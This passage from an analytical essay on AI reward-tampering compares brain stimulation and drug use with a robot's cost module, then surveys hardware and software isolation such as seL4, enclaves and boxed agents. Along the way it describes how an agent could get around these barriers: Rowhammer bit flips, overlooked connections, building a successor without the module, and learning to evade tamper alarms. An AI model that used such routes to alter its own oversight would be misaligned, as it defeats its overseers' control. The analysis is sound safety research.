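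At other times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, and soon afterwards demanded it back. She seems to have judged the device by her ordinary values when she asked for help and by the sensation she expected when she wanted it returned. However, Portenoy and colleagues found that the current also weakened the left side of her body and impaired her verbal abilities, so it may have affected her judgement too.

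Mind Hacks also describes a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a "morphine like" feeling that he grew fond of. But *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a 1963 study of two patients, found that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

Patients who use the dial compulsively are more likely to be written up than patients who leave it alone, so these cases can't show how common the problem is. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports that brain stimulation has been followed by new addictive behaviour in some Parkinson's patients and by recovery from it in others. One 12-month study found no significant long-term difference in the severity of addictive behaviour between patients with stimulators and patients who hadn't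 had surgery. This is only partly reassuring, because doctors choose the stimulation sites and settings to improve movement, which gives these patients much less opportunity to pursue a pleasant sensation than the woman with the dial had.

Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness* describes another case, in which the doctor controlled the stimulator. Matthis Synofzik, a neurologist, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts on a stimulator in a patient's nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and asked the patient at each one about his well-being, anxiety and inner tension. The patient could learn what each voltage felt like, but he would have had to persuade someone else to change the setting.

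### Why most people leave heroin alone

Drugs affect some of the same circuits as electrodes and provide evidence about far more people. *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that heroin makes rats more willing to stimulate the medial forebrain bundle. Almost every adult has heard that heroin produces intense pleasure, but very few take it.

The US National Comorbidity Survey interviewed about 8,000 people aged 15 to 54 in the early 1990s. Anthony, Warner and Kessler published these figures from it in 1994:

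| Drug | Had ever tried it | Share of those who became dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 92% | 15% |
| Tobacco | 76% | 32% |
| Cannabis | 46% | 9% |
| Cocaine | 16% | 17% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23% |

More than 98 per cent of those interviewed had never tried heroin, so knowing about a direct route to reward doesn't by itself make people take it. The figures are old, and the drugs on sale have changed since.

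One explanation is that people use current-objective evaluation, meaning they judge imagined futures by the goals they have now. A mother who imagines becoming addicted foresees neglecting her children, and she hates the idea now, even though she might feel content after each dose. Byrnes explains his own lack of interest in heroin this way, and it would be encouraging if a planner with a fixed cost module reasoned the same way.

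But someone who cared only about future pleasure might also refuse heroin. Users develop tolerance, suffer withdrawal and often die young, so the drug could easily reduce the total pleasure in a life. The price and the risks of overdose and prison would give both kinds of person a reason to refuse, so refusing for those reasons doesn't show which kind someone is.

The table suggests that such penalties explain a good deal of why people avoid addictive drugs. About fifty times as many people had tried tobacco as had tried heroin, although tobacco users were more likely to become dependent. If people mainly wanted to avoid dependence, they should have been at least as wary of cigarettes. The obvious difference is that shops sell cigarettes and the police arrest people for heroin. But tobacco doesn't usually wreck a family within a year, and many smokers start young, before they have thought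 much about the risks, so people's present values could still be part of the reason.

A better test would be a drug that was free, legal, harmless and always pleasant, but that made its users stop caring about their children. Someone who cared only about future pleasure would take it, and someone who judged by present values would refuse. No real drug is like this, but the case of the woman with the thalamic electrode comes closer than most drug use, because her supply was free and legal. Her requests for limits suggest that present values have some influence, but that pleasure may outweigh them once a person has felt it.

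### Whether experience makes the difference

About three-quarters of the people in the survey who had tried heroin never became dependent on it. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that most people refuse heroin only because they have never felt its effects. The people who tried it may also have been more prone to addiction than everyone else, in which case the risk for an average person would be lower. But someone who has tried heroin once has had much less experience of it than the woman had of her stimulator, which she could use at any time.

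Experience isn't always necessary for a first attempt at tampering. People who try heroin for the first time usually know about its effects only from what others have told them. They may take it out of curiosity, to please friends or to escape distress, but in each case they act on a prediction. A self-modelling agent could likewise tamper with its cost module without having done so before, if its planner scored the predicted outcome well.

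Still, in all the brain-stimulation cases, the subjects felt the stimulation before they began seeking it compulsively. The rats first stepped on the pedal by accident, and the woman noticed the erotic sensations soon after the operation. This fits the analysis of the critic module in LeCun's design, which would predict a low cost for a severed line only after learning from readings recorded while the line was down. This evidence is weak, though, because nobody has compared these patients with people who had the same dial and knew what it did but had never turned it.

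Brains may be better evidence about the critic than about the fixed module. LeCun's planner can use the module itself to score an imagined burn, but a person who imagines a burn feels very little of the pain, and imagining a meal doesn't relieve hunger. People seem to judge the future largely by learned expectations, which are much like the critic's forecasts.

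## What hardware and software isolation can guarantee

Drugs or implanted electrodes can reach almost any drive in the brain. Engineers have more control over where they put a cost module and what can access it, so they may be able to isolate it better than the brain isolates its drives. The table lists the main barriers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Barrier | What it prevents | Against whom | What it assumes |
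|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from training | Updates to the module's numbers | The training algorithm | The training code skips the right numbers |
| Read-only memory | Overwriting of the stored module | All software | Nobody replaces the chip |
| Separate process | Access to the module's working memory | Other programs on the same computer | The operating system and hardware work correctly |
| Separate processor | Access through shared memory | All software on the main computer | The designers know every connection |
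| Cryptographic check | Unnoticed changes | Anyone who can't forge the result | The signing key stays secret, and a failed check stops the robot |
| Guarded physical separation | Handling of the hardware | Robots and unauthorised people | Nobody fools, bribes or overpowers the guards |

The order is only rough because a cryptographic check detects changes without preventing them, so engineers usually combine it with another barrier.

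### Frozen numbers in ordinary memory

A cost module excluded from training is "fixed" only in the sense that training doesn't change it. Any program with write permission can still change its parameters, and sometimes a program without that permission can too.

Memory chips store bits as electric charge in tiny cells, and intensive use of some cells can disturb the charge in their neighbours. A Rowhammer attack uses this effect to change data that the attacker has no permission to write. Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar showed in 2025 that such attacks also work on graphics processors, the chips that run most neural networks. In *GPUHammer*, they report flipping up to eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000. According to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, changing a single bit in one of a model's weights could cut its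 accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

A single bit can do this much damage because computers store each weight as a fraction and an exponent. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655, which can outweigh all the other numbers in the network's sums.

If the foundry robot's pain-recognising network were in such memory, one flip could leave it unable to recognise anybody, even though no program had written to it. An agent that wanted a particular false reading would need much finer control than this crude damage requires. The Toronto researchers think those who run cloud services are most at risk, because strangers may share a processor there. But the robot's planner and cost module would also share one if the manufacturer ran both on the same chip.

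NVIDIA recommends error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair small errors. It slows machine learning by up to 10 per cent. The Toronto researchers warned that attacks causing more bit flips might overwhelm it. Just over a year later, *GPUThor* (2026) reported attacks that caused up to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier ones on graphics processors, and concluded that error correction is not a secure defence for these chips.

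### Read-only memory and separate processes

No software can overwrite a true read-only chip, but this protects only the stored copy of the module. To compute a cost, a processor usually copies the module into working memory and writes the result there too. A program could change that working copy. Restarting the robot would restore the module from the chip, which at least limits how long such a change could last.

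Engineers can protect the working copy by running the module as a separate process, with its own memory that other programs can't read or write. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sets up this memory, so a flaw in the kernel may let another program access it. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that mainstream operating systems, with tens of millions of lines of code, contain thousands of faults, and says that Linux has about ten critical exploits a year.

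### A kernel with a proof of isolation

The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, small enough to verify mathematically. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) gave a computer-checked proof that its code strictly follows its specification. As far as they knew, this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Heiser puts the effort at 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code.

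The full guarantee comes from a chain of proofs. One shows that a kernel matching the specification stops programs from changing data without authorisation. Klein's proof shows that the kernel's C code matches the specification. Another shows that the machine code does the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In August 2026, Proofcraft, a company that works on these proofs, completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors (Proofcraft, 2026).

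Programs running on seL4 need a token, called a capability, for each object they use. The foundry robot's engineers could give the planner a capability to send predicted states to the cost module and receive costs back, but none for the module's memory. If its assumptions held, the proof would then guarantee, as no amount of testing could, that no sequence of instructions in the planner could change the module, however intelligent the planner was.

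The engineers would have to set the system up correctly, because the guarantee fails if they give isolated components write access to each other. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else the proofs take for granted:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, stays within its operating conditions, and has not been tampered with.
- About 340 lines of low-level Arm code, which handle entry to the kernel and direct access to hardware, are correct.
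- The kernel correctly manages the processor's caches and its record of recent address translations.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The developers have identified every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs. The proof checker can't confirm that their list is complete.
- No device other than the processor and its memory management unit accesses memory directly, or any device that does behaves properly.
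- For secrecy only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers know that this is false, since the model leaves out timing.

According to seL4, more than 15 years of use have so far revealed no failures of functional correctness in the verified code, while the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. Heiser describes a 2021 contest in which the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers to take over a drone protected by seL4, and none succeeded.

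The foundry robot would make several of the proofs' assumptions harder to meet. Graphics processors access memory directly, so if the module's network ran on one, the engineers would have to trust that processor not to alter memory it shouldn't. Some hardware can restrict which memory a device reaches, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified configurations accounts for such hardware. As of March 2026, the proofs also covered only a single processor core. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if the hardware misbehaves, as it does in a Rowhammer attack. Such an attack could change the cost module by flipping a single bit, even if the kernel worked perfectly.

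Proofs of this kind are becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of proof about the encryption software behind the messaging app Signal. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, but people still have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines that specify what the software should do and how the processor works. AI could probably make it practical to prove that a cost module's code matches its specification, but it is much harder to see how anyone would write a specification for recognising human pain.

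### A separate processor

Engineers could give the module its own processor and memory, and connect it to the rest of the robot by a link that carries only states to the module and costs back. Disturbed memory cells or a misbehaving graphics processor on the main computer then could not alter the module. Software on the main computer could only send it messages, and the code that reads those messages could be short enough to verify.

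This works only if the two processors have no connection besides the link. They might share a power supply or a casing, and designers can overlook such connections. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. They used an algorithm that repeatedly varied the connections on a board of transistors and kept the circuits that scored best. Some of the successful circuits picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating a signal, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial.

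The algorithm had no information about radio. It found this solution by testing each circuit on real hardware, in a room that happened to contain radio waves. LeCun's planner searches inside a world model, so it would find an overlooked connection only if the world model had learned about it. The evolved circuit also received a signal without altering another device. The experiment is therefore good evidence that designers can miss a connection, but much weaker evidence that an agent could use one to change a cost module.

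### Cryptographic checks and trusted enclaves

A cryptographic hash function turns the module's contents into a short fingerprint. Changing even one bit gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different module with the same fingerprint. A separate checker could recompute the fingerprint regularly and stop the robot if it had changed.

The check detects a change only when it runs. If the planner requested ten costs a second and the checker ran once an hour, an altered module could supply up to 36,000 costs before the change was detected. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the module's inputs. The coding agent that removed the markers from its log would have passed the check, because its checking functions had not changed.

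The checker also has to confirm that the module it examined is the one running. For this, chipmakers offer trusted enclaves, protected parts of a processor that keep their data from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement of which code they ran. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) discusses TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest enclave protections from three chipmakers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers extracted secret keys from fully updated machines, in some cases including the keys that sign these statements. Someone with a signing key could presumably certify that the approved cost module was running when it wasn't.

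*TEE.fail* (2025) describes an attack that requires physical access to fit a small device to a machine's memory, as well as control of its operating system. Two attacks from the previous month, Battering RAM and WireTap, also used a physical device but worked only with an older type of memory. Intel maintains that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections. Schneier replies that they are exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. A software-only agent would have to get a person to fit the device, but a robot that repaired computers might be able to do it alone.

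### A locked room

The manufacturer could keep the module in a guarded room and connect it to the robot by radio. This would keep the robot from physically reaching the module as long as the guards did their job.

But the robot would need a rule for what to do when the connection failed. If it stopped, anyone who could jam the signal could halt it, perhaps beside the furnace. If it continued with its fast Mode-1 policy, it would be acting without the cost module, so losing the connection would be another way to escape the module's control.

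### What perfect isolation would leave open

A cost module that nobody could alter would still depend on the information it received. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots that plan with world models. Attackers can corrupt the training data, cameras, maps, memory or software updates, and a small error can grow with each step the world model predicts. The paper describes a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action look safe. A perfectly isolated cost module would contribute to this illusion, because it would correctly assign a low cost to the safe outcome that the world model wrongly predicted.

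Some of these attacks can perpetuate themselves. An attacker might train the robot on a false association that has no effect until the robot sees a certain ordinary object. If the robot then stores the result as normal experience, later training may strengthen the association. In LeCun's design, the critic could also learn from such records. An agent with something like the delusion box could falsify its observations without an outside attacker.

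Isolation also does not protect the link from the module's output to the planner. The module could sign each cost it sent so that the planner could reject forged ones, but a signature can't make the planner use the real cost. Engineers could instead let the motors move only when the module approved. This would change LeCun's design considerably, because his module helps the planner compare plans, whereas a module that approves actions needs a limit on how high a cost is acceptable. The module would also still be evaluating whatever predicted states it received, accurate or not.

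The robot might help to build a successor that had no cost module. The manufacturer could also create one without the robot planning it, for example by training a cheaper model to imitate recordings of the robot's behaviour and leaving the module out. The original module would remain intact, and the only protection inside the agent would be its planner's prediction of what the successor would do. A realistic agent would reject a successor that would behave badly by its present cost, but an ignorant agent might see no difference.

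Finally, the people who maintain the module need a way past every barrier to repair it. They can make mistakes, as when a configuration error connected Claude to the real internet during tests that the evaluators believed were closed. The manufacturer could require two engineers to approve every change. That would help against one careless or dishonest engineer, but not against a false fault report that convinced both.

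### Whether barriers can keep up with the agent

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to "scale indefinitely with agent capabilities", because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. They prefer to remove the agent's incentive to tamper. The failures of error correction and trusted enclaves support their doubt, especially because human researchers caused them. The record of seL4 is evidence against that doubt, but only for the parts of a system that the proofs cover.

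The usual response is several layers of defence. In a comment on Schneier's post, Rob Stubbs argues that enclaves are valuable against malicious software but that protecting a whole system from physical attack requires hardware designed to resist tampering. Three barriers that each stopped 90 per cent of attempts would let only 1 in 1,000 through if they failed independently, but barriers often share a weakness. For example, a memory error might defeat both the boundary between two processes and a fingerprint check running on the same processor.

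An agent could also keep trying. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of success each time, it would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. If each failed attempt had a 50 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that led someone to shut the agent down, its chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 1 in 500.

These calculations treat attempts as random, but a capable agent might study the barriers and wait until it expects to succeed. It might also learn to avoid triggering the alarm, as the REALab agents did when they trained with a tampering detector. Everitt and colleagues therefore seem right about an agent with a strong reason to get through the barriers, though even an imperfect barrier may be enough when the reason is weak.

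A barrier deters an agent much better when the agent looks only a short way ahead. In the earlier five-step example, a planner with a misled critic cut the output line because this had a total cost of 9, compared with 10 for honest work. If a better lock raised the cost of opening the casing from 3 to 5, cutting the line would total 11, and the planner would leave the line alone even though it could still break the lock. Over fifty steps, however, honest work would total 100, so opening the casing would have to cost more than 94 to deter the planner.

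### A sealed room and a limited horizon

Cohen and colleagues designed a boxed agent that combines isolation with a short horizon. Their design isolates the whole agent, whereas LeCun's requirement concerns only the cost module. The agent prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the same room types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. The computer has a formally verified operating system and no connection to the outside. If the operator presses the button to open the room's door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. A time limit ends the episode if nobody opens the door.

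The design needs both the sealed room and the limited horizon. Without the sealed room, the agent might affect the outside world and benefit before the episode ended. It might also persuade the operator to do something outside that would bring it more reward later, if its horizon were not limited. With both in place, nothing the agent causes outside can affect the rewards it is trying to maximise.

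But the agent has to learn this, and its past rewards also fit a more dangerous belief, as with Cohen's magic box. It might suspect that its reward is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory, even if someone changes that number after the episode. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that leads to such a change.

Cohen and colleagues try to rule out such beliefs by favouring world models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, and the agent plans with whichever model is most probable. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to represent those events during the episode, which should take extra memory. If it needs 20 more cells than an otherwise equal model, it starts out about a million times less probable when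 β is 0.5, but only about eight times less probable when β is 0.9.

Theorem 5 calls a world model benign if the rewards it predicts match some feature of the real world that does not depend on the agent's outside influence during the episode. The theorem states that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually plan only with benign models. It assumes that:

1. The agent considers a set of world models that includes a perfectly accurate one.
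2. Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the perfectly accurate one.
3. Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The physical design adds the requirement that no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

The second assumption is the most open to question. In support of it, Cohen and colleagues found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard, but they present this only as a proof of concept. The third assumption depends on hardware that could fail in the ways described above. The room is meant to be "opaque to all known ways that information can traverse space", but the evolved circuit used radio, a well-known channel that nobody had considered.

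The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes pass before the agent uses only benign models. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, makes only informal claims about this early period. The agent should soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, probably well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A harsher memory penalty might lengthen the early period, because it also counts against accurate models that need a lot of memory.

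The agent could still threaten the operator with harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would carry little weight, since the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could respond by doing nothing.

The foundry robot couldn't work under these conditions, because every casting it moves changes the world outside the box. A boxed agent could plan the day's deliveries and print the plan for an operator, who would have to rate it before anyone carried it out, and so without seeing whether it worked.
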